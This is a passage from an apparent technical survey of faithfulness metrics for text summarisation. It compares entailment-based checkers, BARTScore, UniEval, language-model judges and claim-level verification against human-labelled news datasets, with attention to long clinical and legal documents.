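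- [2, 0, 0, 0, 1] for the sentence about the mayor

A convolution as wide as the histogram then turns each list into one number. In effect, it is a weighted sum of the counts,

$$s_j = \sum_{h=1}^{H} w_h\, c_{hj}$$

where $c_{hj}$ is the number of scores in bin $h$ for summary sentence $j$, and $w_h$ is the learned weight of that bin. The final score is again the average over the summary's sentences. The actual metric uses 50 bins, so it has only 50 weights to learn, and 10,000 of FactCC's synthetic examples were enough for that.

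In principle, the histogram could help with the corrected council sentence because it distinguishes two middling scores from three low ones. But it doesn't record which source sentences produced the scores, or whether those sentences fit together. Two sentences about different budgets could give the same counts as two about the same budget.

### How well SummaC did on its own benchmark

The table gives balanced accuracy on the six news datasets of the *SummaC* benchmark, with a separate threshold tuned for each dataset. "Whole article" is an entailment model that receives the full article and full summary at once.

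| Dataset | Whole article | FactCC | QuestEval | SummaC-ZS | SummaC-Conv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoGenSumm | 57.6 | 63.1 | 62.6 | 70.4 | 64.7 |
| XSumFaith | 57.5 | 57.6 | 62.1 | 58.4 | 66.4 |
| Polytope | 61.0 | 61.0 | 70.3 | 62.0 | 62.7 |
| FactCC test set | 61.3 | 75.9 | 66.6 | 83.8 | 89.5 |
| SummEval | 66.6 | 60.1 | 72.5 | 78.7 | 81.7 |
| FRANK | 63.6 | 59.4 | 82.1 | 79.0 | 81.6 |
| **Average** | 61.3 | 62.8 | 69.4 | 72.1 | 74.4 |

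SummaC-Conv has the best average and processed about 433 documents per minute, against 23 for QuestEval. *SummaC* describes its metrics as performing strongly across the board, which seems generous for scores of 62.7 and 64.7. SummaC-Conv's results differ by 27 points between datasets, more than the gap between the best and worst averages in the table. FactCC did well on its own test set but poorly on most of the others, which suggests that its synthetic errors resemble those of some summarisers much more than others.

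*SummaC* attributes its success to splitting the texts into sentences, but its experiments suggest that the choice of entailment model mattered at least as much. With a model trained only on MNLI, splitting both texts raised SummaC-ZS's average score from 56.4 to 70.3. With a model also trained on Vitamin C, another entailment dataset, the average was 72.1 whether or not the texts were split. The weak models of 2019 evidently explain much of what Falke and colleagues found, since an attention model from that period reached only 56.9 with SummaC-ZS.

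SummaC-Conv scored 74.7 with the source split into blocks of two sentences and 74.4 with single sentences. The small difference suggests that claims in news summaries seldom need to be checked against two source sentences at once, or at least that these datasets seldom test it. *MiniCheck* (2024) ran SummaC on a more varied set of texts and found that it worked better with whole paragraphs, because most of the claims in that set had to be checked against several sentences.

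Another solution is to choose which source sentences to join. *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* (2024) introduces InFusE, which ranks the source sentences by their entailment score for a given summary sentence and adds them to the premise one at a time in that order. For the corrected council sentence, the two highest-ranked sentences are the two it needs. But the ranking still scores each source sentence on its own. A contract's definition of "Business Day" implies nothing about a payment deadline by itself, so the definition could rank low even if the deadline depends on it.

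### AlignScore and MiniCheck: larger chunks and harder training

Later checkers work with longer passages and are trained on data closer to the task. AlignScore, from 2023, is a single model that scores how well one text supports another. It was trained on 4.7 million examples from many tasks, including entailment, question answering, fact verification and summarisation. According to *MiniCheck*, AlignScore splits the source at sentence boundaries into chunks of about 350 words and scores each summary sentence against every chunk. Like SummaC-ZS, it then takes the highest score for each sentence and averages these scores. The council article fits into one chunk, so the evidence for the corrected sentence stays together.

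But having two sentences in the same chunk doesn't guarantee that the model will combine them. *MiniCheck* argues that earlier checkers were bad at this, and at checking every fact in a sentence that contains several. Its remedy is training data in which a claim is only supported if the model combines sentences. One of its two methods starts from about 400 claims on Wikipedia:

1. GPT-3.5 splits a claim into its separate facts.
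2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support the fact together but not individually.
3. GPT-4 writes a short document that contains all these sentences in its own words. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes the document again with one of the sentences left out. If a check confirms that the missing fact no longer follows, this version becomes an unsupported example.

The council article is much like a document from step 3. Without its second sentence, it would not support the claim about a 12 percent cut, although most of the words would still match. A model that relies on word overlap would therefore get many of these examples wrong in training.

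The check in step 4 matters because 53 percent of the shortened documents still supported the claim and had to be discarded. The other method produces more realistic texts. It splits about 300 news articles into three chunks each, has GPT-4 summarise each chunk in one sentence, and removes source sentences to see which facts lose their support.

Together, the two methods produced 14,000 examples, and most versions of MiniCheck also train on 21,000 from ANLI. Three of the researchers checked 80 examples by hand and found that about a fifth of the automatic labels were wrong. Still, on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of ten labelled datasets, the best version reached a balanced accuracy of 74.7, compared with 70.4 for AlignScore and 59.9 for the same model trained without the synthetic examples.

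*MiniCheck* also tested two steps that other systems add before checking. Splitting each summary sentence into separate facts lowered the best version's accuracy by 1.4 points. Rewriting sentences so that they make sense alone, for example by replacing "it" in "Mayor Ana Ruiz opposed it", lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. The second result is surprising, since a checker that receives one summary sentence at a time doesn't have the earlier sentence that explains "it". Perhaps the models infer the meaning well from the source, as *MiniCheck* suggests, but a wrong inference could make a checker miss the difference between opposing a cut and opposing a whole budget.

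### UniEval: a yes-or-no question

UniEval doesn't output an entailment class. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*, fine-tuned the language model T5 to answer yes-or-no questions about a text's quality. For faithfulness, the question is "Is this claim consistent with the document?" The score comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to the two answers:

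$$s = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.06 and "No" 0.54, the score is 0.1. UniEval scores each summary sentence against the source and averages the scores. The same model can rate fluency, coherence or relevance when given a different question.

The model was trained first on 185,523 examples from related tasks, including entailment and general yes-or-no questions, and then on 30,000 faithfulness examples based on CNN/Daily Mail. Half of the faithfulness examples were human-written summaries, and half were corrupted versions with changed numbers, swapped names, antonyms or missing parts. The entailment examples in the first stage contributed most. Removing them lowered the faithfulness-only version's correlation with human consistency ratings on SummEval from 0.472 to 0.417.

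About a third of the first-stage examples train the model to recognise the opening sentence of a news article. Zhong and colleagues included this task because news stories tend to start with their main points. This training has no obvious use for hospital records, where the first line may be a date and a bed number.

### BARTScore: how probable is the summary?

BARTScore asks no question at all. BART generates text one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, use these probabilities to score a summary that already exists. If $x$ is the source and $y_1, \dots, y_m$ are the tokens of the summary, then

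$$\text{BARTScore} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

The original formula is a weighted sum with equal weights for all tokens, and *Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis* (2022) writes it as the average shown here. Scores range from minus infinity to 0, with no natural threshold between faithful and unfaithful. The version usually applied to summaries is a BART model fine-tuned to write CNN/Daily Mail summaries.

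Suppose BART gives the wrong number "20" in the council summary a probability of 0.01, the right number "12" a probability of 0.6, and each of the other 16 words a probability of 0.5. The faulty summary then scores −0.92 and the corrected one −0.68, so the corrected summary ranks higher, as it should. But a faithful rewording ("Councillors voted for a spending plan ...") uses less predictable words. If each had a probability of 0.3, the rewording would score −1.20, below the summary with the wrong number.

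BARTScore measures how predictable a summary is, which depends only partly on whether the summary is true to its source. Consistent with this, Yuan and colleagues report that BARTScore's Pearson correlation with the labels Wang and colleagues collected for QAGS was 0.735 on CNN/Daily Mail but only 0.184 on XSum, where summaries copy less. UniEval's faithfulness-only version had correlations of 0.682 and 0.461 on the same data. A metric chosen only for its result on CNN/Daily Mail could therefore be unreliable for a summary that puts a clinical record into plain language.

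### Input limits and training text

| Metric | Source text processed at once | Main training text |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 512 tokens, including the summary sentence | 1 million synthetic examples from CNN/Daily Mail |
| SummaC-ZS | One sentence, for any number of sentences | MNLI and Vitamin C |
| SummaC-Conv | One sentence, for any number of sentences | The same, plus 10,000 FactCC examples |
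| AlignScore | Chunks of about 350 words, for any number of chunks | 4.7 million examples from several tasks |
| MiniCheck (Flan-T5 version) | Chunks of about 500 words, for any number of chunks | 14,000 synthetic examples from Wikipedia claims and news, plus 21,000 from ANLI |
| UniEval | Whole source, though T5's original training used 512-token passages | 185,523 examples from related tasks, plus edited CNN/Daily Mail summaries |
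| BARTScore | 1,024 tokens | CNN/Daily Mail summaries |

A later and larger MiniCheck model accepts 32,000 tokens. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) used it in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* to process more of a document at once. They noted that most of the other metrics assume a source short enough to process whole.

### What should matter in long, technical documents

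Truncation is the most obvious danger. English text has roughly 1.3 tokens per word, so BARTScore's 1,024-token limit allows almost 800 words. That is enough for an average CNN article but less than 3 percent of a 27,631-word government report, the average length in one collection mentioned earlier. Any correct statement taken from the rest of the report would look unsupported. Even a 32,000-token limit would fall slightly short of a report that long. FactCC's limit cuts many news articles in half, though this does less harm when the main facts come first.

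Splitting the source avoids truncation but separates evidence that belongs together. A 500-word chunk is enough for the council article, but not for a contract clause that depends on a definition many pages earlier. MiniCheck isn't trained on such cases either, since its synthetic documents have fewer than 500 words. *MiniCheck* also acknowledges that its test data contain no claims whose evidence is far apart. Retrieving relevant passages from across the source before scoring could help, if the search finds all of them.

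Metrics that take the maximum score are also more prone to false support when the source is long, because a single wrong high score is enough. If an entailment model wrongly gives a high score to one in 1,000 irrelevant pairs, and these mistakes are independent, an unsupported sentence would appear supported in about 3 percent of 33-sentence articles but in 63 percent of 1,000-sentence records. SummaC-Conv depends less on the maximum, but hundreds of irrelevant sentences add to the count in the lowest bin of its histogram, and the weight of that bin was learned from news articles with far fewer sentences.

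The effect of unfamiliar terms is harder to predict. The closest evidence in *SummaC* comes from training the same kind of model on different datasets. SummaC-Conv scored 62.4 with a model trained on SNLI's image captions and 73.0 with one trained on MNLI, which covers more kinds of writing. The datasets differ in other ways too, but the gap suggests that a checker needs training on text somewhat like the text it checks. Mujahid and colleagues similarly suspect that jargon and long, complex sentences make BARTScore less stable on court judgments.

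Clinical language could mislead an entailment model even when every word is familiar. In a hospital note, "warfarin held" means the doctors paused the drug. A model trained on news and Wikipedia might take "held" to mean "kept", and so accept a summary in which the patient stayed on warfarin and reject one in which the doctors paused it. Training on clinical notes might correct this mistake, but a longer input limit would not.

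## Language models as judges of faithfulness

A language-model judge is a general language model prompted with a source, a summary and a question about whether the summary is faithful. It needs no training for the task, and its answer can be a yes or no, a rating or a list of errors. Researchers began testing ChatGPT as a judge within months of its release in late 2022, on the same news datasets they had used to test older metrics.

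### The ChatGPT prompts of 2023

Luo, Xie and Ananiadou (2023), in *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization*, gave GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, an article and a summary. Their prompt defined a summary as consistent if the article supports all its information, and asked for a yes or no. A second prompt asked the model to explain its reasoning step by step before answering. They counted hedged replies such as "mostly consistent" as a no. The table gives balanced accuracy on the *SummaC* datasets:

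| Dataset | Yes or no | Step by step | SummaC-Conv |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoGenSumm | 63.3 | 74.3 | 64.7 |
| XSumFaith | 64.7 | 63.1 | 66.4 |
| Polytope | 56.9 | 61.4 | 62.7 |
| FactCC test set | 74.7 | 79.5 | 89.5 |
| SummEval | 76.5 | 83.3 | 81.7 |
| FRANK | 80.9 | 82.6 | 81.6 |
| **Average** | 69.5 | 74.0 | 74.4 |

With the step-by-step prompt, ChatGPT did about as well on average as SummaC-Conv, even though SummaC-Conv had a threshold tuned on labelled examples from each dataset and ChatGPT had no such tuning.

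On five of the six datasets, however, ChatGPT accepted more than 95 percent of the faithful summaries but also many of the unfaithful ones. On Polytope, that acceptance rate combined with a balanced accuracy of 61.4 percent implies that it caught at most 28 percent of the unfaithful summaries. Luo and colleagues suspect that it relied on word overlap, since many unfaithful summaries in these datasets are article sentences with one small change. For example, when an article reported that people on welfare made up half of a rental company's income, ChatGPT accepted a summary that left out "half of". The exception was evidently XSumFaith, where the summaries reword the article more and ChatGPT was more likely to judge a summary unfaithful.

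ChatGPT did detect the missing "half of" when it was given the faulty sentence alongside a correct one. On the 373 sentence pairs collected by Falke and colleagues, it picked the correct sentence 85.2 percent of the time, slightly more often than people did (83.9 percent). But someone checking a real summary has no correct version to compare it with.

Luo and colleagues also asked the model to rate summaries from 1 to 10 and compared the ratings with the human labels in FRANK. The Pearson correlation was 0.50 for CNN/Daily Mail summaries, 0.34 for XSum summaries, and 0.70 for both together. The combined figure is probably higher because XSum summaries contain more errors, so a judge can raise the correlation just by rating them lower as a group. A test that mixed news with medical records could inflate a metric's correlation in the same way.

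ChatGPT also sometimes lowered consistency ratings because a summary left out details, which does not make a summary inconsistent. It gave 1 out of 10 for this reason to a one-sentence summary about the former footballer Paul Merson's unhappiness with an England call-up, while three experts gave the same summary full marks for consistency. Even when asked for its reasoning, ChatGPT sometimes answered first and explained afterwards, so the explanation could not have influenced the answer.

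Wang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?*, tried two other scales on SummEval, whose summaries are of CNN/Daily Mail articles. One prompt, called direct assessment, asked for a consistency score from 0 to 100, and the other for one to five stars. The table gives Spearman correlations with human consistency ratings, computed in two ways:

| Metric | Among summaries of the same article | Across all articles |
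|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.160 | 0.137 |
| BARTScore, best version | 0.401 | 0.379 |
| ChatGPT, 0 to 100 | 0.432 | 0.339 |
| ChatGPT, stars | 0.419 | 0.356 |

ChatGPT was better than BARTScore at ranking summaries of the same article but worse at ranking summaries of different articles. When measured by Pearson's correlation, ChatGPT did better in both cases. Comparing summaries of different articles is closer to how a hospital would use a metric, since it would apply one threshold to many records.

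The 0-to-100 prompt told ChatGPT to consider whether the summary "does reproduce all facts accurately", which can be read as asking for completeness. In the example Wang, Liang and colleagues print, ChatGPT listed omissions as well as inaccuracies. *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023) tested prompts with added definitions, detailed steps or an instruction to act as a human annotator. These additions changed the correlations on SummEval considerably but seldom improved them.

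### G-Eval and the weighted score

Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, addressed a problem with asking for a rating, which is that models nearly always reply with a whole number and tend to favour one, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5. Many summaries then tie. G-Eval instead weights each possible score $s_i$ by the probability $p(s_i)$ that the model gives it:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i)\, s_i$$

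GPT-4's output did not include these probabilities at the time, so Liu and colleagues asked it 20 times and used the share of replies with each score as an estimate. If the faulty council summary got five 2s, twelve 3s and three 4s, its score would be 2.9. A summary with twelve 3s and eight 4s would get 3.4, although the most common reply is 3 for both.

G-Eval's prompt describes the task and the criterion, and the model first writes its own list of evaluation steps, which then becomes part of the prompt. The table compares its correlations with human consistency labels (Spearman for SummEval, Pearson for the two QAGS datasets):

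| Metric | SummEval | QAGS, CNN/Daily Mail | QAGS, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 0.382 | 0.735 | 0.184 |
| UniEval | 0.446 | 0.682 | 0.461 |
| G-Eval with GPT-3.5 | 0.386 | 0.477 | 0.211 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | 0.507 | 0.631 | 0.558 |

G-Eval with GPT-4 lost little of its agreement with human ratings on XSum, unlike BARTScore. The result depended heavily on the model, because GPT-3.5 did poorly with the same method. The weighting hardly mattered for faithfulness, since removing it lowered GPT-4's correlation on SummEval only from 0.507 to 0.501.

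Liu and colleagues also found that G-Eval with GPT-4 gave higher average scores to summaries written by GPT-3.5 than to those by professional writers, even where human judges preferred the writers' version. They warn that a judge model may use the same criteria for a good summary as the model that wrote it. The evidence for bias is weak because the human judges barely agreed with one another in this comparison. But such bias would be a serious problem when language models write most of the summaries.

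### Checking one claim at a time

By 2026, it was common for judges to check each claim in a summary separately instead of giving one overall score. The approach follows FActScore, a 2023 method for checking long machine-written texts, and has three steps:

1. A language model splits the summary into atomic claims, each stating a single fact.
2. The judge decides whether the source supports each claim.
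3. A formula combines the verdicts.

The splitting prompt in *MaxIM* (2026), which describes a system for summarising text as it arrives, asks for complete sentences with one fact each. The model must replace pronouns with nouns and leave nothing out. For the council summary, the result might be:

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The council approved a budget. | Supported |
| The budget cuts library funding by 20 percent. | Not supported |
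| Ana Ruiz is the mayor. | Supported |
| Ana Ruiz opposed the cut. | Supported |

Three of the four claims are supported, so the summary scores 0.75. A judge asked for one overall score might give it 70 out of 100, but a reader couldn't tell from that number whether the summary has one serious error or several trivial ones. With the list of claims, the reader can see which claim is wrong. Checking claims also avoids the problem described earlier with question-answering metrics, where correct phrases fail because the questions about them repeat an error.

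The score depends on how the model splits the summary. If the model listed "The budget cuts library funding" as a separate claim, four of five claims would be supported and the score would rise to 0.80. If it merged the two claims about Ruiz, the score would fall to 0.67. The model must also resolve what "it" refers to in the second sentence, usually without seeing the source. If the model wrote that Ruiz opposed the budget, a strict judge would reject that claim too, and the score would drop to 0.50.

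*CREDENCE* (2026) therefore requires a list of claims to cover the whole sentence, keep every name, and contain no near-duplicates, since repeating a claim gives it extra weight. The lists can be long: *Averaging Bias* (2026) reports an average of about five claims per sentence in two datasets of labelled summaries, compared with two in the council example.

Models seem to split text into claims accurately. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims by hand and found one factual error and three missing claims, though the texts were general answers rather than summaries. But splitting can lose the connection between facts. If a summary says that doctors stopped a drug because of bleeding, the source may support that they stopped the drug and that there was bleeding, but not that the bleeding was the reason.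 This might be one reason splitting sentences slightly lowered accuracy in *MiniCheck*.

### How the formula changes the verdict

Suppose a judge scores supported claims 0.95 and unsupported ones 0.05. The table compares the council summary with an invented discharge summary of 50 claims, one of which gives the wrong dose:

| Formula | Council summary | Discharge summary |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims supported | 0.75 | 0.98 |
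| Harmonic mean of the scores | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| Lowest score | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Number of unsupported claims | 1 | 1 |

The share of supported claims is a mean, so it can hide a single error, just as QAGS and SummaC can. The discharge summary would pass a threshold of 0.9. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) uses a harmonic mean, which gives more weight to low scores, with a threshold of 0.5. This method would reject the council summary but still pass the discharge summary.

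Scoring a summary by its lowest-scoring claim reveals a single error in a short or long summary, but one wrong verdict is then enough to reject a faithful summary. If a judge wrongly rejects 1 percent of supported claims, and these mistakes are independent, it would reject 4 percent of faithful four-claim summaries and 39 percent of faithful 50-claim summaries. A doctor can use an error count to see how much there is to check, but a wrong dose counts the same as a wrong ward number. Which formula agrees best with people also depends on the labels, because a person's verdict on a sentence can behave like an average over its claims.

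*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* ran four claim-based methods with GPT-5.4. One calculates the share of claims that are supported, and another first removes claims irrelevant to the query. A third averages scores between 0 and 1, but it looks for evidence with Google Search, so it tests whether a claim is true rather than whether the source supports it.

### A human check on 120 summaries

*A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* applied claim-by-claim judging to 50,400 summaries of conversations, including business meetings and medical consultations. It split the summaries into 1.1 million claims. Three other models checked these claims against the summaries and rejected 0.22 percent. The main judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, then checked the claims against the conversations, and each summary's score was the share of its claims judged to be supported.

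To test the judges, three graduate students labelled the claims in 120 summaries, 20 from each of six kinds of conversation. A majority vote gave 2,625 labels. The students' agreement was 0.63 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a balanced accuracy of 87.1 percent, GLM-4.7 had 85.3, and the older GPT-4o had 77.4. The weakest of the seven judges scored 74.9.

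These figures may be somewhat too high, because the labels were not fully independent of language models. In difficult cases, the students could consult at least three models before deciding. Software also highlighted the parts of the conversation most similar to each claim, up to 2,048 tokens, which could have drawn the students' attention away from evidence elsewhere in a long meeting. The single accuracy figure covers all six kinds of conversation, so it doesn't show how well the judge did on the 20 medical summaries.

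The study doesn't report how many unsupported claims the judge caught, but its other numbers allow an estimate. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected only about 5 percent of all claims, so it can't have wrongly rejected much more than 5 percent of the supported ones. If the 120 summaries are typical, a balanced accuracy of 87.1 means it caught between 74 and 80 percent of the unsupported claims. By this estimate, it did far better than ChatGPT did on Polytope but still missed at least one unsupported claim in five.

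### What a rating responds to

Vasava and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, examined how two small judges, Themis and Prometheus, arrive at a rating internally. Both are open models fine-tuned to rate text from 1 to 5. The researchers used GPT-4o to insert single errors of eight types into CNN/Daily Mail summaries. Four types affected the facts, such as swapped names, changed numbers and negations, and four affected readability, such as misspellings. They analyzed 200 pairs of clean and faulty summaries for each type.

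They ran a judge on a faulty summary but replaced its internal values at one point with those from the clean summary. They then measured how much of the original rating came back:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{X_{\text{patched}} - X_{\text{faulty}}}{X_{\text{clean}} - X_{\text{faulty}}}$$

Suppose the expected rating $X$ is 4.5 for the clean summary, 2.5 for the faulty one and 4.0 after the replacement. The replacement recovers 1.5 of the 2 points lost, an effect of 0.75, so the point where it was made carries much of the information about the error.

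Both judges worked in two stages. In roughly the first half of their 32 layers, attention (the mechanism that relates words to one another) detected the error and passed the result to the final position in the text. Later layers turned it into a rating, which became readable at layer 26 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus. Vasava and Jiang found the same layers when they repeated the test on XSum, so these judges do not seem to need a different process for summaries that copy less.

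The final ratings varied by type of error. Themis gave 2 for swapped names and negations but 3 for changed numbers, the same as for misspellings. Prometheus gave 1 for swapped names and negations and 4 for most other errors. Rating changed numbers so leniently would be dangerous in medicine, where a wrong dose can do more harm than a wrong name.

Vasava and Jiang analysed only pairs in which the error changed the judge's rating, so their results describe only how judges process the errors they detect. The general model that Themis is based on changed its rating for only about 39 percent of the pairs, while Themis did so for many more. These models are far smaller than the leading judges of 2026, which may work differently.

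### Rewording the prompt

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how much a judge's scores change when its prompt is reworded without changing its meaning. They had a language model write four rewordings of existing judge prompts for several tasks, and people confirmed that the versions described the same evaluation. Five models then scored the same texts with all five versions of each prompt. Across 12 datasets, this gave 825 combinations of task, model and prompt.

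| Condition | Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) |
|---|---|
| Same prompt, five runs, minimal randomness | 0.89 |
| Same prompt, five runs, normal randomness | 0.39 |
| Human annotators, reworded instructions | 0.80 |
| Models, reworded prompts, average | 0.40 |
| Models, reworded prompts, groundedness only | 0.69 |

The average for reworded prompts comes from the detailed results by task and model, while the paper's text gives an even lower figure of 0.24. Groundedness, or whether an answer follows from given evidence, is the closest of these tasks to faithfulness and was the most stable, with agreement from 0.55 for GPT-4o to 0.90 for Kimi-K2.5. Judgments of faithfulness may therefore be more stable than the headline result suggests, although the test used short answers to questions, not summaries.

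The evidence on summaries is less reassuring. When Subasic and colleagues used SummEval to rank four models, rewording the judge's prompt changed the models' positions in 40 percent of comparisons. Agreement between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 was also lower on summarisation (0.25) than on more objective tasks (0.82). They conclude that summaries are hard for both models to judge, but agreement would also be low if summaries were hard for only one of them. Their summarisation prompts covered coherence and fluency as well as consistency, so judgements of faithfulness alone might be more stable.

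On three datasets with human labels, none of them for summaries, correlation with those labels differed by at most 0.02 between the original prompt and the best rewording. Rewording the prompt can therefore change a judge's verdicts on individual texts while barely changing its correlation with human labels across a dataset.

One remedy is to run all five prompts and accept a score only if more than half of them agree on it. On one dataset, this raised the correlation with human scores to 0.63, from 0.54 for a plain average of the five. But when the score was a rating rather than a yes or no, only 59 percent of cases reached a majority, and a person would still need to decide the rest.

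### Longer inputs and higher costs

Judges avoid several limits of the older metrics. DeepSeek-V3.2 accepts 160,000 tokens, or roughly 120,000 words, so a contract's definition on page 2 and a clause on page 40 fit in the same input. A judge isn't restricted to answers that are names or nouns, so it can check whether "shall terminate" should be "may terminate". It has probably also been trained on enough clinical text to match "afebrile" with "no fever". But that background knowledge can also lead it to accept plausible statements that are missing from the source.

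Checking claims separately can be expensive for long documents. Verifying 50 claims against a 30,000-token source in separate calls means processing 1.5 million tokens of source text. *MaxIM* verifies claims in batches, and *VERDI* (2026) has the judge extract the claims, check them and combine the verdicts in a single call. For shorter texts, the cost is small. The conversation study cost about $2,300 for 50,400 summaries, or less than five cents each, including writing them.

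A judge can give different answers on different runs, even with the same prompt and the least random setting. The conversation study evaluated 8,400 summaries three times, and agreement between the runs on faithfulness scores was 0.912, where 1 is perfect. The older metrics normally return the same score each time, and anyone can keep a copy of the program. A company can change or withdraw a hosted model, which makes earlier scores hard to reproduce. Wang, Liang and colleagues ran their tests on the ChatGPT website in February and March 2023, before they could use an official API, and acknowledge that others would have trouble repeating them.

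## Agreement with human labels on news summaries

Most of the results so far depend on fewer than 10,000 labelled news summaries, and nearly every comparison uses the same three sets of labels. Wang and colleagues collected the first set so they could test QAGS. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) had experts and online workers rate the same summaries. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) also recorded the type of each error.

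| Labels | Labellers | Unit | CNN/Daily Mail summaries | XSum summaries | Agreement among labellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS | 3 online workers | Sentence, yes or no | 235 | 239 | 0.51 (CNN/Daily Mail), 0.34 (XSum) |
| SummEval | 3 experts and 5 online workers | Whole summary, 1 to 5 | 1,600 | none | 0.71 (experts) |
| FRANK | 3 online workers | Sentence, yes or no, with error type | 1,250 | 1,000 | 0.58 |

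The QAGS counts come from *TRUE* and the QAGS agreement figures from *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*. An agreement of 0.34, where 0 is chance level, means the workers often disagreed when judging individual sentences of BBC summaries, which limits how well any metric can agree with them.

### Experts and online workers

The SummEval summaries come from 16 systems, each applied to the same 100 articles. Two of the three expert raters had published papers on summarisation, and the third had written a thesis on it. In the first round, their agreement was 0.41, lower than the online workers' 0.49. They then reviewed ratings that differed by more than two points, this time seeing one another's scores, and agreement rose to 0.71. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that this could have pulled ratings towards the average, so the higher figure partly reflects discussion.

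The experts' average ratings barely correlated with the workers'. For an article about a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover, a summary claiming that the incident "was caught on a manhole cover" got 2.0 for consistency from the experts and 3.4 from the workers. Another summary repeated a word ("camera camera camera") but was factually correct, and it got 5.0 from the experts and 3.2 from the workers. The workers were evidently rating their overall impression. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025), a study of summaries in several languages, used only two of SummEval's four criteria because earlier trials with all four had produced agreement near zero.

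Fabbri and colleagues compared how metrics and the experts ranked whole systems. They used Kendall's tau, which is the share of system pairs that a metric and the experts put in the same order, minus the share in opposite orders. A version of ROUGE that counts runs of three words had the highest value for consistency, 0.71. But the average length of the passages a summary takes from the article, which measures copying and doesn't test meaning, reached 0.65. It ranked 82 percent of the pairs as the experts did. The comparison didn't include QAGS or the other factuality metrics, but any metric that does well on these summaries could do so largely because it rewards copying.

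SummEval also contains few errors. Of the 17 system versions rated, 14 averaged above 4.6 out of 5 for consistency. The editors' highlights averaged only 4.47, because many included links and teasers for other articles.

### FRANK and the difference between collections

Pagnoni and colleagues got much better labels from online workers. Workers had to score at least 85 percent on a test before starting, and the researchers kept checking their work with planted errors. On a sample of 20 summaries, the workers' majority verdicts agreed almost perfectly with an expert's (0.86). Training and a narrower question may matter more than expertise, at least for news, which requires little specialist knowledge.

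The workers found at least one error in 43 percent of the CNN/Daily Mail summaries and 92 percent of the XSum summaries. This gap is what let ChatGPT's ratings look better on the two collections together than on either alone. Pagnoni and colleagues removed the effect with partial correlations. For a metric $x$, a human label $y$ and one outside factor $z$, such as the collection, the partial correlation is

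$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xz}^2)(1 - r_{yz}^2)}}$$

If a metric has a correlation of 0.5 with the human labels, but which of the two collections a summary comes from has a correlation of 0.6 with the metric and 0.7 with the labels, then the partial correlation between metric and labels, controlling for collection, is only 0.14. Most of the apparent agreement came from differences between the two collections.

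With the collection and the summarising system controlled for in this way, every metric correlated poorly with human labels. The highest Pearson correlation was 0.27, for BERTScore applied to the summary and the article, followed by FactCC at 0.20. ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, scored 0.14, higher than the question-answering metrics QAGS (0.06) and FEQA (0.00). FactCC's correlation was 0.36 on CNN/Daily Mail but 0.07 on XSum, where summarisers often add information that isn't in the article. FactCC was trained on artificial errors, mostly swaps and negations, which don't include added information of this kind.

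### TRUE and its wrong labels

The eleven datasets in *TRUE* contain about 105,000 examples, but only 5,245 are summaries, all of news articles. Most of the rest are single statements paired with short passages from Wikipedia. Three metrics did clearly better than the others, with average AUCs of 81.5 for a large entailment model, 81.4 for SummaC-ZS and 80.7 for Q², a question-answering metric that compares answers by entailment. BARTScore came next with 72.2. Averaging the three best metrics' scores raised the AUC to 86.0, which suggests that these metrics make different mistakes.

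The average combines very different results for the two news collections. On the QAGS labels, BARTScore had an AUC of 80.9 for CNN/Daily Mail but 53.8 for XSum, which is close to guessing. All three of the best metrics also got worse once the source exceeded 200 tokens, although two still had AUCs above 82.5 in the group with the longest sources. Those sources start at roughly 500 tokens, or about one page of a contract. A later paper, *TrueTeacher* (2023), still compared its trained checker with earlier metrics on only the five news datasets.

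*TRUE* also includes a manual check of the labels. Of 80 examples that all three of the best metrics had misclassified, 35 had the wrong label, compared with 10 in a random sample of 100. The metrics were therefore somewhat better than their scores, and the hardest examples are the least useful for choosing between them because their labels are wrong more often.

### Newer summarisers, subtler errors

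By 2022, many of the labelled summaries came from systems that nobody used any more. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* tests whether this matters using AggreFact, a collection of nine labelled datasets containing 9,319 summaries of CNN/Daily Mail and XSum articles. Depending on the dataset, the labellers were researchers, trained annotators or online workers, and they marked words, sentences or whole summaries. AggreFact converts these labels to a single yes or no for whether each summary is factually consistent. For 100 summaries, the labels in two datasets conflicted, and the AggreFact researchers settled these themselves.

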